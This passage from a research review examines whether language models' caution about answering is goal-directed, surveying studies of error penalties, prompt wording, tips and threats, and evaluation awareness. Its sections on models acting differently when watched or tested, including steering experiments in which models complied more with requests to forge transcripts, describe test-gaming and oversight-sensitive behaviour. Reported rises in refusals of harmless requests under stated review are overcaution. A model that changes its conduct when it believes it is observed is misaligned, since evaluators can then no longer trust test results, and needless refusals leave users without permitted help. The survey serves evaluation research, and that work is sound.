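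The reward above can be derived from error penalties. Suppose the program submits an answer whenever *c* is at least some threshold *t*, and scores it 1 − *t* if correct and −*t* if wrong, which is the usual scoring rule on a different scale. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, the score is *cy* − *c*²/2, and doubling this gives the reward. Wu, Liu and colleagues derived the same reward in a similar way after their attempt with random thresholds failed. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a related idea, training a model's confidence scores against several acceptable error rates at once.

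Mohamadi and colleagues compared this approach with their own on MATH. They trained a model to state its confidence and had a program withhold answers when that confidence was below the break-even value. The two approaches were about equal at a penalty of λ = 0, but at λ = 10 the confidence model abstained on 54.7% of the problems and earned about 19 fewer points per 100 problems than the model trained at that penalty.

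Coarse confidence estimates explain part of the gap. Raising the program's threshold from 0.83 to 0.91 withheld another 41% of the model's answers. About 92% of those were right, so submitting them would have raised the score slightly even at λ = 10. For many of them, the model's confidence was probably given as 0.9, just below the new threshold. He and colleagues found that a model they trained in the same way gave its confidence only to one decimal place. In their comparison, training a model directly to abstain earned a higher overall score at 30 billion parameters but a lower one at 4 billion.

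A system that combines a model's stated confidence with a program can adapt immediately to any penalty, including one not used in training. But only the program adapts, because the model gives the same answer and the same confidence whether an error loses 1 point or 100. The system's caution would therefore pass a devaluation test even if the model had no tendency to avoid errors.

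## Telling models they are watched, and changing whether they expect a test

Announcing a penalty implies that someone will grade the answers, but most penalty experiments use prompts with no mention of a grader. Researchers can add a sentence saying who is watching or grading. They can also keep the prompt the same and change the model's test awareness, which is its internal or stated recognition that an exchange is probably an evaluation.

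These manipulations can give misleading results. A sentence about a safety reviewer may act as an instruction to be careful, even if the model has no expectation about tests. An edit inside the model adds no words to the prompt, but it may change more than the expectation.

### Debates with an audience

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates among copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each, four copies debated whether artificial intelligence is conscious, writing 40 messages over ten rounds. The debates differed only in a notice in the system prompt, which had five versions, each used in 20 debates.

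The main measure was word variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The table shows how much it rose between the first and last rounds.

| Content of the notice | Rise in word variety | Average message length |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers observe, record and evaluate the session | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| The same monitoring, without mention of a university | 24.2% | 1,208 characters |
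| An automated AI auditor does the monitoring, and no humans observe | 22.2% | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody observes or evaluates the session | 20.6% | 1,198 characters |
| University researchers are the audience but do not monitor or evaluate | 17.7% | 1,239 characters |

Word variety differed across the five versions overall (p = 0.031). After correction for multiple comparisons, only the top and bottom rows differed reliably from each other, by about one standard deviation. The 4.3-percentage-point gap between the top row and the unobserved debates was not reliable after the same correction, so the paper's title goes beyond its results. Word variety in the debates with an AI auditor did not differ reliably from any of the others, although the researchers suggest that human observers have a stronger effect than automated ones.

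The effect on length was more consistent, though small. Messages for a passive audience were about 3% longer than the rest.

The paper reports that two separate runs gave almost identical averages, for example 24.8% both times for the strictly observed debates. With 20 debates per version in each run, the averages would normally differ by a point or two, so the runs may have overlapped.

Even a larger effect would reveal little about caution, because the debaters had no question to decline or harmful request to refuse. The emotional tone of their messages did not differ reliably between versions. In the excerpts that Covas and Hidalgo Toledo quote, the observed models differed from the unobserved ones in style, writing numbered lists with bold headings instead of flowing prose.

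### A stated grader and refusals

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, measured refusal, a form of caution. They gave four open models 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. Each request came with one of five notices. The baseline only described the model as a helpful assistant, and the other four added a sentence about logging or review. Another model judged the 47,880 replies without seeing the notices.

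| Added to the baseline notice | Change in refusal of harmful requests | Change in refusal of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| The company logs responses to improve its service | +2.5 points | +0.4 points |
| An AI safety team reviews the logs | +7.1 points | +1.8 points |
| A configuration tag marks the exchange as a safety evaluation | +9.0 points | +3.0 points |
| The conversation is a formal safety evaluation that reviewers will score | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |

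Telling models that the conversation was recorded had less than a fifth of the effect of telling them it was a formal safety evaluation. The models seem to have responded mainly to what the observer was looking for. The first two rows are especially useful to compare because both notices mention logging and neither uses the words "test" or "evaluation". Adding a mention of the safety team raised refusal of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language.

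A model might refuse more harmful requests when a notice tells it to expect a safety reviewer because it aims for a good mark, because it has a habit of refusing more whenever a prompt mentions safety, or because it reads the notice as an instruction. The larger change on harmful requests doesn't show which explanation is right, because a general push towards refusal would also have more effect on requests that the model was already close to refusing.

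The extra refusals of harmless requests are hard to explain as an attempt to score well, since a competent safety reviewer would have no reason to reward them. Such refusals rose by 1.1 points in English and 4.5 points in the Indian languages. The models may be less able to recognise harmless requests in those languages, which would explain some of the unnecessary caution.

Researchers could reverse the incentive with a notice describing a formal safety evaluation in which reviewers deduct points for unnecessary refusals. A model aiming for a good mark should then refuse fewer borderline requests, while a model that reacts to the words "safety evaluation" would still refuse more.

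Larger models do not all respond in the same direction. In the draft technical report *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, Jonnalagadda (2026) told six models that the exchange was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review it and compare it with the model's behaviour in ordinary use. On prompts from alignment tests, this notice raised refusals by 5.4 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and lowered them by 6.7 points in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The other four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed no detectable change.

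The shifts were much larger in an earlier phase of the same project, at +21.7 and −33.9 points, but only on a selected subset of prompts from another dataset. Jonnalagadda also tried each of the three statements alone, and none had a detectable effect, so it is unclear whether mentioning the reviewers, the evaluation or the comparison mattered most.

Hedging has received less attention. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in exam-style and ordinary wording. The exam-style prompts lengthened its reasoning by hundreds of characters, sometimes more than 1,000, with little consistent gain in accuracy. In another comparison, prompts that praised caution led to more hedging and fewer confident errors, while those that praised competence led to shorter, riskier answers.

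The exam-style prompts also asked the model to show its work and had a more careful tone, and praise for caution is close to an instruction to be cautious, so neither comparison isolates the effect of expecting a grader. None of these experiments varied both whether the prompt mentioned a grader and how many points the model got for abstaining.

### Finding and steering test awareness

Researchers have to find the expectation inside the model before they can change the expectation itself. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, found it in three open models with 32 billion parameters: Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, and Distill-Qwen, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. NeurIPS lists the paper as *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, after people's tendency to behave differently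 when they know they are being watched.

The researchers wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair named a plausible website or organisation, and the other named an obviously invented one, such as a web domain containing the word "mock". Another language model then read the three models' reasoning and marked passages where they considered whether the user was testing them.

For each passage, Abdelnabi and Salem averaged the model's activations and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that weighs each number in the activations, to distinguish these passages from ordinary reasoning about the task. It classified 93–95% of new passages correctly. The probe's weights form a direction, *m*, that points towards test awareness. The researchers found the 800 sets of weights in the model most closely aligned with it and changed each set, *w*, by the rule

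*w* → *w* + α*m*

Steering with a positive α should increase test awareness, and a negative α should reduce it. On the paired requests, QwQ mentioned a possible evaluation in 17.7% of its replies without steering, 57.9% with a positive α and 0.8% with a negative α. The other two models' rates changed in the same directions.

The effect on harmful behaviour was harder to find. Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change in how often the models carried out the paired requests or those in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. They suspected that their judge was missing partial refusals, so they wrote 150 more pairs of tasks with a clearer measure of compliance. In a typical pair, the model was asked to forge an academic transcript from either Stanford University or "Test University" by calling a document generator, and any non-empty call counted as compliance.

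| Model | Steering | Complied, real name | Complied, invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | none | 36.2% | 69.7% |
| QwQ-32B | more awareness | 56.3% | 85.2% |
| QwQ-32B | less awareness | 28.8% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 20.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | more awareness | 22.2% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | less awareness | 41.8% | 68.0% |
| Distill-Qwen | none | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| Distill-Qwen | more awareness | 27.5% | 40.2% |
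| Distill-Qwen | less awareness | 9.4% | 15.4% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied more when steering increased their test awareness. This fits the idea that a model that expects a test thinks its actions will have no real consequences. Qwen3 instead complied about twice as often when steering reduced its test awareness. Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that a hidden expectation of being tested had been making it comply less.

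If so, increasing Qwen3's awareness should have made it comply less, but its compliance rose slightly. With about 150 tasks per condition, changes of 2 to 5 points could easily be due to chance. The edits also differed in size. Abdelnabi and Salem kept α below 0.07 when increasing awareness but let it go almost as low as −0.35 when reducing it. Perhaps the larger edit weakened Qwen3's refusals in some other way.

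Without steering, all three models refused less often when asked to forge a transcript from the invented "Test University" instead of Stanford. QwQ's rate of non-compliance fell from about 64% to 30%. A forged Stanford transcript could deceive an employer, but hardly anyone would be deceived by one from a university that doesn't exist. The drop therefore resembles outcome devaluation, because the models refused less when refusing had lost most of its value.

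A habit of being less cautious whenever a prompt contains the word "test" would produce the same result. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using a realistic name and stating in the prompt that no such university exists, which would remove the harm without using a name that signals a test. They would also need to check what the forged documents say. In one reply, Qwen3 used the tool to write a fake celebrity endorsement but labelled it as fictional, and the measure would count this as full compliance.

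### The opposite result in the same model

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, also reduced test awareness in QwQ-32B, but found that the model refused less. They compared the activity of individual neurons during sentences that mentioned a test with their activity during the rest of the model's reasoning. They then took the neurons that differed most and held the activity of each at its ordinary average.

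In the main experiments, holding 5,000 neurons in this way reduced the share of replies that mentioned a test from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to at most 1.4%. QwQ's refusal rate also fell, and it kept falling when the researchers held more neurons, even though its replies already almost never mentioned a test.

To check whether the missing sentences explained this, Feng and colleagues looked at questions on which QwQ never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 54.5%. Something other than the wording of the model's reasoning must therefore have changed.

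Many of the neurons also pushed the model towards refusing. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations can largely control refusal, so the researchers repeated the intervention while keeping the neurons' original contribution along that direction. The fraction of the fall in refusals due to this direct push is

(refusals with the contribution kept − refusals without it) / (refusals with no intervention − refusals without it)

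It came to about half (48–57%). The disappearance of sentences about tests explained at most 4–10%. The remaining 39–47% could come from awareness that the model didn't express, or from other internal changes.

The finding makes any steering result harder to interpret, including those of Abdelnabi and Salem. When they increased QwQ's awareness, it also described the scenario as hypothetical more often, in 71.2% of replies instead of 32.0%. A model has less reason to refuse if it becomes more convinced that a university is imaginary, but it may have more reason if it also becomes more convinced that someone is testing its ethics. The two interventions could have had opposite effects on QwQ because they changed these beliefs in different proportions, or because the tasks differed.

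### Why recognising a test can raise or lower caution

Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, provide some evidence that the kind of test matters. They ran Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful prompts, chosen because they often led the model to mention a test. A second model sorted these mentions by what the user was supposedly testing.

| What Qwen3 thought the user was testing | Share of all replies | Refused |
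|---|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| Its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| Its limits or ethics | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Some prompts lead to both more talk of tests and more refusals, so the researchers also compared replies to the same prompts. Qwen3 complied 57.3% of the time when its reasoning mentioned the user testing its abilities and 25.2% when it mentioned the user testing its limits. The researchers then inserted sentences of each kind into its reasoning to test for a causal effect. The paper reports the direction of the result inconsistently, so the correlation is the safer evidence.

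Recognising a test can make a model look more cautious than it would be in ordinary use. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, raises a similar concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model mentioned evaluations less and misbehaved more when Anthropic steered it against an internal feature for fake or suspicious content.

Recognising a test can also make a model ignore stated stakes. If a prompt states that a wrong answer about a drug dose will harm a patient, a model that thinks the patient is fictional may see no one to protect by abstaining. It might answer at every level of stated harm in the experiment, yet abstain when a real nurse asks the same question. An abstention rate that stays the same as stated harm rises would then be poor evidence about whether the model's caution is goal-directed.

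The explanation applies less easily to the flat penalty sweeps, because points are a normal part of a test. Wang and colleagues addressed the model as an expert test-taker, so recognising the test gave it no reason to dismiss the scoring rule.

But a model might doubt that its answers will be scored by the announced rule. If it recognised questions from GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam, it could assume the usual benchmark scoring, which doesn't penalise wrong answers, and guess regardless of the penalty announced in the prompt. The four-box gambling task has no familiar scoring rule, which would explain why models that barely reacted to penalties on GPQA responded to points in that task. This is speculative, since none of these experiments has tested whether models believe the scoring rule.

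### How often models recognise a test

Estimates of how often models mention a possible evaluation vary widely. In Abdelnabi and Salem's experiment, the three unsteered models did so in 7–23% of their replies. According to the LessWrong review *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. These figures are not directly comparable because they come from different prompts and definitions of awareness.

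A model may also distinguish tests from ordinary use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that could tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models tested. Given one prompt of each kind, the best probe for each model would rank the evaluation prompt as more test-like at least 70% of the time. But such a probe could be detecting the style of the prompts, so its success doesn't show that the distinction affects the model's behavior.

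Training seems to affect how often models mention tests. Feng and colleagues compared versions of OLMo 3 from three stages of training. The model mentioned tests at similar rates after training on example answers and after training on preferences, but much more often after the final stage, RLVR, in which a model practises extensively on questions that a program marks. If the model learns to recognise such questions, penalty experiments on reasoning models may be especially likely to trigger test awareness.

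### Four controls and their limits

A researcher could check whether test awareness is distorting an experiment on abstention by asking the same questions in exam-style prompts and in prompts that resemble ordinary use. Each prompt would have two versions, one that states a harm from wrong answers and one that doesn't. The following abstention rates are invented to show three possible results.

| Possible result | Exam-style, no harm | Exam-style, harm | Realistic, no harm | Realistic, harm |
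|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting a test adds caution | 40% | 55% | 20% | 35% |
| Expecting a test makes the harm seem fictional | 20% | 22% | 20% | 45% |
| The model ignores the harm everywhere | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The useful quantity is the effect of the stated harm in realistic prompts minus its effect in exam-style prompts. It is zero in the top row, where the model responds equally to the harm in both settings but starts from a higher rate in the exam. In the middle row it is 25 − 2 = 23 percentage points. A researcher who used only exam-style prompts in that case would see only the 2-point effect and might wrongly conclude that the model abstains out of habit.

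Writing realistic prompts is difficult. Even when Abdelnabi and Salem used plausible names, the models sometimes suspected a test, and these prompts produced 36–47% of the passages that showed awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depends more on whether the task is plausible than on whether the scenario is realistic, so adding a hospital and a worried nurse to a multiple-choice physics question would probably not help much. The same paper found that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated awareness. Removing them may be easier than making prompts realistic.

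Realistic and exam-style prompts may also differ in ways unrelated to whether a model expects a test. The six models Jonnalagadda tested refused 7.5 to 13.0 percentage points more often on prompts that other researchers had labelled as evaluations, but this could be because those prompts covered more sensitive topics.

Matched prompts without stakes avoid some of these differences, since only the stated harm changes. But the sentence about harm could make the model suspect a test, because ordinary users rarely say that a life depends on the answer. It would be better to mention a patient in both prompts and vary only whether the treatment depends on the model's answer. The prompts would then be about equally dramatic, though the one in which the treatment depends on the answer might still seem more contrived.

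Another approach is to measure awareness in each reply and adjust for it statistically. This works badly if the measure misses awareness that the model doesn't express. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models they had trained to add type hints, a kind of code annotation, more often during evaluations. After they removed every detected mention of a test from one such model's reasoning, a 7.0% gap between evaluations and ordinary use remained. In a smaller replication with another model, the gap was 65.3%.

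Abstention experiments are especially prone to this problem because many ask for a single letter or a short answer. In a LessWrong post, *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, similarly trained models usually stated nearly all of their awareness, but significant unstated awareness appeared when they were told to answer immediately without reasoning.

Statistically adjusting for test awareness can also get the direction of its effect wrong. In the original paired requests, QwQ carried out 16.4% of tasks when its reasoning showed test awareness and 38.8% when it didn't. Awareness seemed to go with refusal, but steering QwQ towards awareness made it comply more on the transcript tasks. Abdelnabi and Salem think the requests that raised no suspicion were less harmful.

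Jonnalagadda had a related problem when testing whether stated awareness explained Qwen3's extra refusals. On 63 prompts, stated awareness seemed to account for a shift of about 22 percentage points, but on 100 new prompts the estimate was −1.7 points. Jonnalagadda also cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who added sentences about being tested to the reasoning of eight open models, or removed such sentences, and found little effect on behaviour.

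Steering can change a model's awareness of a test without changing the prompt, even when the model doesn't state that awareness, but it may also directly make the model more or less cautious. Feng and colleagues could correct for part of this direct effect because earlier research had identified a direction for refusal. An abstention experiment would need an equivalent direction for "I don't know" and a comparison in which researchers steer the model by the same amount in an unrelated direction.

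Varying the stakes as well as steering the model would make the experiment less dependent on that correction. If reducing test awareness only pushed the model away from abstaining in general, it should abstain less often whether or not the prompt mentions a harm. If the model had been treating the harm as fictional, it should instead abstain more often, mainly on prompts where a wrong answer would hurt someone.

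## Prompt wording, tips and threats

To raise the penalty for errors from 0 to 100 points, a researcher has to change the prompt, and the new wording may make a model more cautious regardless of the scoring. *Honesty over Accuracy* gives both versions of one such prompt. The version without a penalty already lets the model reply "I don't know". The 100-point version adds 29 words, which list the scores for a correct answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know" and tell the model to maximise its expected reward. The extra length, the three new numbers, the second mention of "I don't know" or the stated penalty for wrong answers could each make the model abstain more often, even if it never calculates that an answer now needs a 99% chance of being right.

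### How much wording matters

Early studies of prompt sensitivity measured accuracy. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capitalization and the punctuation after "Answer". They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks. The median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest gap for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points.

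In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with reworded instructions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one model's performance by 28% on average and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. A rewording that seems harmless with one model may therefore harm another's performance.

Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring method, as Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* Many older tests compare the probabilities of the answer options or look for an exact string, and can mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 versions of each prompt. On a set of science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% when they used option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged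 the written replies, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation across 12 prompts and is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

Average accuracy can stay stable even when results on individual questions change. When people checked a sample of the answers, all 12 prompts gave the same result, right or wrong, on 73% of the questions overall but on only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. Rewording therefore changed the result on nearly half of these hard questions, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. This matters for penalty experiments because a higher penalty should also mostly affect questions where the model is uncertain.

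The way replies are classified also affects measured abstention. Moon classified the same replies with a language model, which judged whether each reply attempted an answer, and with a phrase search, which looked for wording such as "I don't know" in the first sentence. The language model counted about 20% of the replies to the original scoring rule as abstentions, and more than a third of these had no such phrase in the first sentence. If a new prompt only led a model to move "I don't know" from the end of its reply to the start, the phrase search would record a rise in caution.

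Even irrelevant text can change a model's answers. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for instructions that were irrelevant to the task but raised accuracy, such as a persona or a ritual. With the best of these, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73% on seven benchmarks, compared with 60% for a standard prompt to reason step by step. But they tried about 100 candidates for each benchmark, so a typical irrelevant prompt probably has a much smaller effect.

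*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes a control for length. On a test of social bias, extra steps with minimal content changed the scores of six models by less than 4 percentage points, whereas steps that strongly invoked bias lowered the scores by 2.3 to 22.0 points. Length alone may therefore matter little. A single irrelevant sentence would still be a risky control, because it might have an unusual effect.

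### Changes in abstention without new payoffs

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic problems in which every conclusion was either true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. In one reply, a model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The extra option had little effect on ordinary four-option questions.

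Ling and colleagues argue that the models could answer the questions they had declined, since they got about 66% of them right once "Unknown" was no longer available. But guesses on true-or-false questions are right half the time, so a model that knew only a third of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 66%. Many of the abstentions may therefore have reflected real doubt. The experiment still shows a possible problem with penalty studies, because if only the prompt with a penalty offers a way to abstain, the new option could explain the whole effect.

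Moon's results show how much the wording of a single rule can matter. Each of these prompts set the required confidence at 75%, and the rates are averages over all twelve model versions.

| How the prompt stated the rule | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Original wording, with the score for abstaining in brackets | 20% |
| Three points lost for an error | 24% |
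| Reply "I don't know" below 75%, for 0.75 points | 35% |

The range across these wordings is 25 percentage points, far more than the effect of raising the required confidence. When a sentence in the prompt allowed the models to say "I don't know" but gave no threshold, they abstained on 55% of the questions.

Training a model on thresholds did not make it robust to prompt wording. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain according to the threshold in the prompt, using examples at 50% and 90%. At 75%, a threshold it had not seen in training, the model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, it answered 93–94%. The added sentence gives no reason to answer, since "I don't know" is also a short reply. The model seems to have learned a habit that depended on the format of its training prompts. A version trained on four thresholds adjusted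 more sensibly to new ones, but the same sentence made it answer 93% of the questions.

Pressure from a user can also change how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models evidence along with a claim about the answer. When the evidence was neutral and a user insisted on the claim, OpenAI's gpt-oss abstained 41.3 percentage points more often than without the claim. When the claim instead appeared as a confident earlier reply from the assistant, Gemma abstained 31.9 points less often. No payoff changed in either case. But the insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and a reply that it could not confirm it counted as an abstention, so the request itself may explain part of the increase.

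Responding to wording can also be reasonable. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) removed the correct option from maths questions, so abstaining was always the best choice. For each model, the analysis used questions that the model had consistently solved when the correct option was present. Varying the error penalty among 0.5, 1 and 2 points changed the share of invalid choices by at most 1.5 percentage points in any of the six models. Telling the models to abstain if no option was valid reduced that share by 8 to 30 percentage points, compared with stating the penalty alone.

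A goal-directed model could behave in the same way, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that models follow words instead of incentives. With 4 points for a correct answer, the break-even confidences at the three penalties are 11%, 20% and 33%. A model that wrongly gave one of the remaining options a 50% chance of being right should choose it at every penalty, and a model that noticed the correct answer was missing should always abstain. The instruction also provided useful information, because a model told that every option might be wrong should be less confident in its choice. A response to wording is evidence against a goal only if the new words change neither the payoffs nor the chance of being right.

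### Tips and threats

Some users offer language models money for good answers or threaten them over bad ones. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) took the idea of tipping from a social media post and tested offers of $1 to $1,000. Such an offer gives the model an apparent incentive, but it doesn't state what the model gains or loses by declining to answer.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, compared a plain prompt with eight that added a tip, threat or emotional appeal. One offered a trillion dollars for a correct answer, and another threatened to kick a puppy if the model was wrong. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each answered 198 GPQA Diamond questions and 100 MMLU-Pro engineering questions, 25 times per question with each prompt.

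The average effects were mostly small. Each benchmark had 40 comparisons with the plain prompt. Five were statistically significant on GPQA Diamond and 10 on MMLU-Pro, while chance alone would produce about 2 on each. The largest gain was nearly 10 percentage points, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro, with a prompt that offered a billion dollars and described a mother with cancer. The prompt also told the model that it was an expert, so the reward may not have caused the gain.

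Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points and fell by as much as 35. Some of these changes could be due to chance. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, the difference between two sets of 25 trials has a standard error of 14 points, so a few differences of 35 points would be unsurprising among 198 such questions. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions a prompt would help with.

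This experiment measured only accuracy, not caution. The best choice among options A to D is the one most likely to be correct, whether a correct answer earns nothing or a trillion dollars. A tip could raise accuracy only by making the model work harder or otherwise answer better, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether a tip would change when a model abstains.

A fairer test would offer "I don't know" as an option. If the model's caution is goal-directed, a tip for a correct answer with no penalty for a wrong one should make it abstain less often, and a threat to harm the puppy if it answers wrongly should make it abstain more often. If tips and threats both made it abstain more often, it would probably be reacting to the dramatic wording.

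Evidence of this kind is scarce. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests abstention on questions with images, comes close. It includes an "extreme" prompt whose writer claims to face prison and a fine if the model makes mistakes. But the prompt also tells the model to answer only if it is "super confident" and to say "I Don't Know" if it is unsure, which alone could increase abstention. Removing the threat while keeping this instruction would separate the two effects.

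Researchers could also mistake distraction for caution. Meincke and colleagues tested one prompt that was an email threatening to shut the model down unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. Both Gemini models did worse with this prompt because they sometimes discussed the email instead of answering the question. In an abstention experiment, a careless scorer might count those replies as refusals to guess.

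### Keeping the words and changing the payoffs

Suppose a test again has equal numbers of questions on which a model has a 30%, 60%, 80% or 95% chance of being right. A correct answer always earns 1 point, and abstaining earns 0 unless the prompt states otherwise. The table compares the best policy with three hypothetical conditional habits. A model with the first habit abstains on half the questions whenever the prompt mentions points. A model with the second abstains more when the largest number in the prompt is higher, and one with the third abstains more when an error loses more points.

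| Prompt | Goal-directed | Habit: "points" | Habit: largest number | Habit: loss for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error loses 1 point | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| An error loses 9 points | 75% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Abstaining loses 9 points, an error loses none | 0% | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| An error takes away 9 "zobs" | 75% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| An error loses 1 point, and the test has 9 pages | 25% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
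| An error or an abstention loses 9 points | 0% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The third prompt swaps the payoffs but keeps similar wording about losing points. Abstaining is now the worst choice, so this prompt shows whether a model abstains more just because it sees "loses 9 points". The invented unit, zobs, shows whether the model reacts to the word "points", provided the prompt tells it to collect as many zobs as possible. The irrelevant page count shows whether the model reacts to large numbers.

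None of these three controls detects a habit of abstaining that depends on the loss for an error, because that habit produces the same abstention rates as the goal. The last prompt detects it, because only the goal-directed model stops abstaining when an abstention loses as much as an error. Asking the model separately which choice earns more would help show whether a model that fails this test has misread the rule.

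In the penalty sweeps described so far, abstaining never lost points. A model that abstained more at higher penalties could therefore have been pursuing a goal or following a habit that depends on the penalty for an error.

### Comparing paraphrases with penalties

A researcher should also state each penalty in several ways and use the same wordings for every penalty. The abstention rates below are invented.

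| Error penalty λ | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Wording D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 31% | 24% | 27% | 25% |
| 9 | 21% | 36% | 27% | 32% | 29% |

If the researcher had used wording A at λ = 1 and wording B at λ = 9, abstention would have seemed to rise by 18 percentage points. Swapping the wordings would have made it seem to fall by 10. Using every wording at both penalties avoids this mistake, because the penalties can then be compared within each wording. The increases are 3, 5, 3 and 5 points, averaging 4.

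The analysis can divide each abstention rate into four parts:

abstention = overall average + effect of the penalty + effect of the wording + interaction

The interaction is how much the wording changes the effect of the penalty. It is small here, so the 4-point increase in abstention doesn't depend on a particular wording. But that increase is much smaller than the 13- to 15-point differences between wordings at the same penalty, and the best policy in the earlier example would have increased abstention by 50 points.

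*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) makes a similar comparison for models that imitate people in psychology experiments. In one experiment, DeepSeek V3.2's score varied by 13.3 percentage points across three paraphrases and by 24.4 across four ways of setting up the simulated participant. For another model and experiment, the ranges were 2.4 and 3.2 points, so wording mattered almost as much as the set-up. A range over four conditions also tends to be wider than a range over three, even when the conditions have no real effect, so the difference between 2.4 and 3.2 may mean very little.

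The average should include every paraphrase that keeps the prompt's meaning. For Gemma, the main experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used only the paraphrase with the strongest response out of 20. Choosing a prompt this way can show what a model is able to do, but it exaggerates how reliably the model does it. Wu and colleagues reported results for all three versions of their prompts.

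Paraphrases can expose a habit triggered by a particular phrase, but only if some of them omit that phrase. If the general idea of a penalty triggers the habit, every accurate paraphrase would trigger it too. The model would then abstain consistently more often across all the wordings, just as it would if it were pursuing a goal, so researchers still need prompts in which abstaining loses points.
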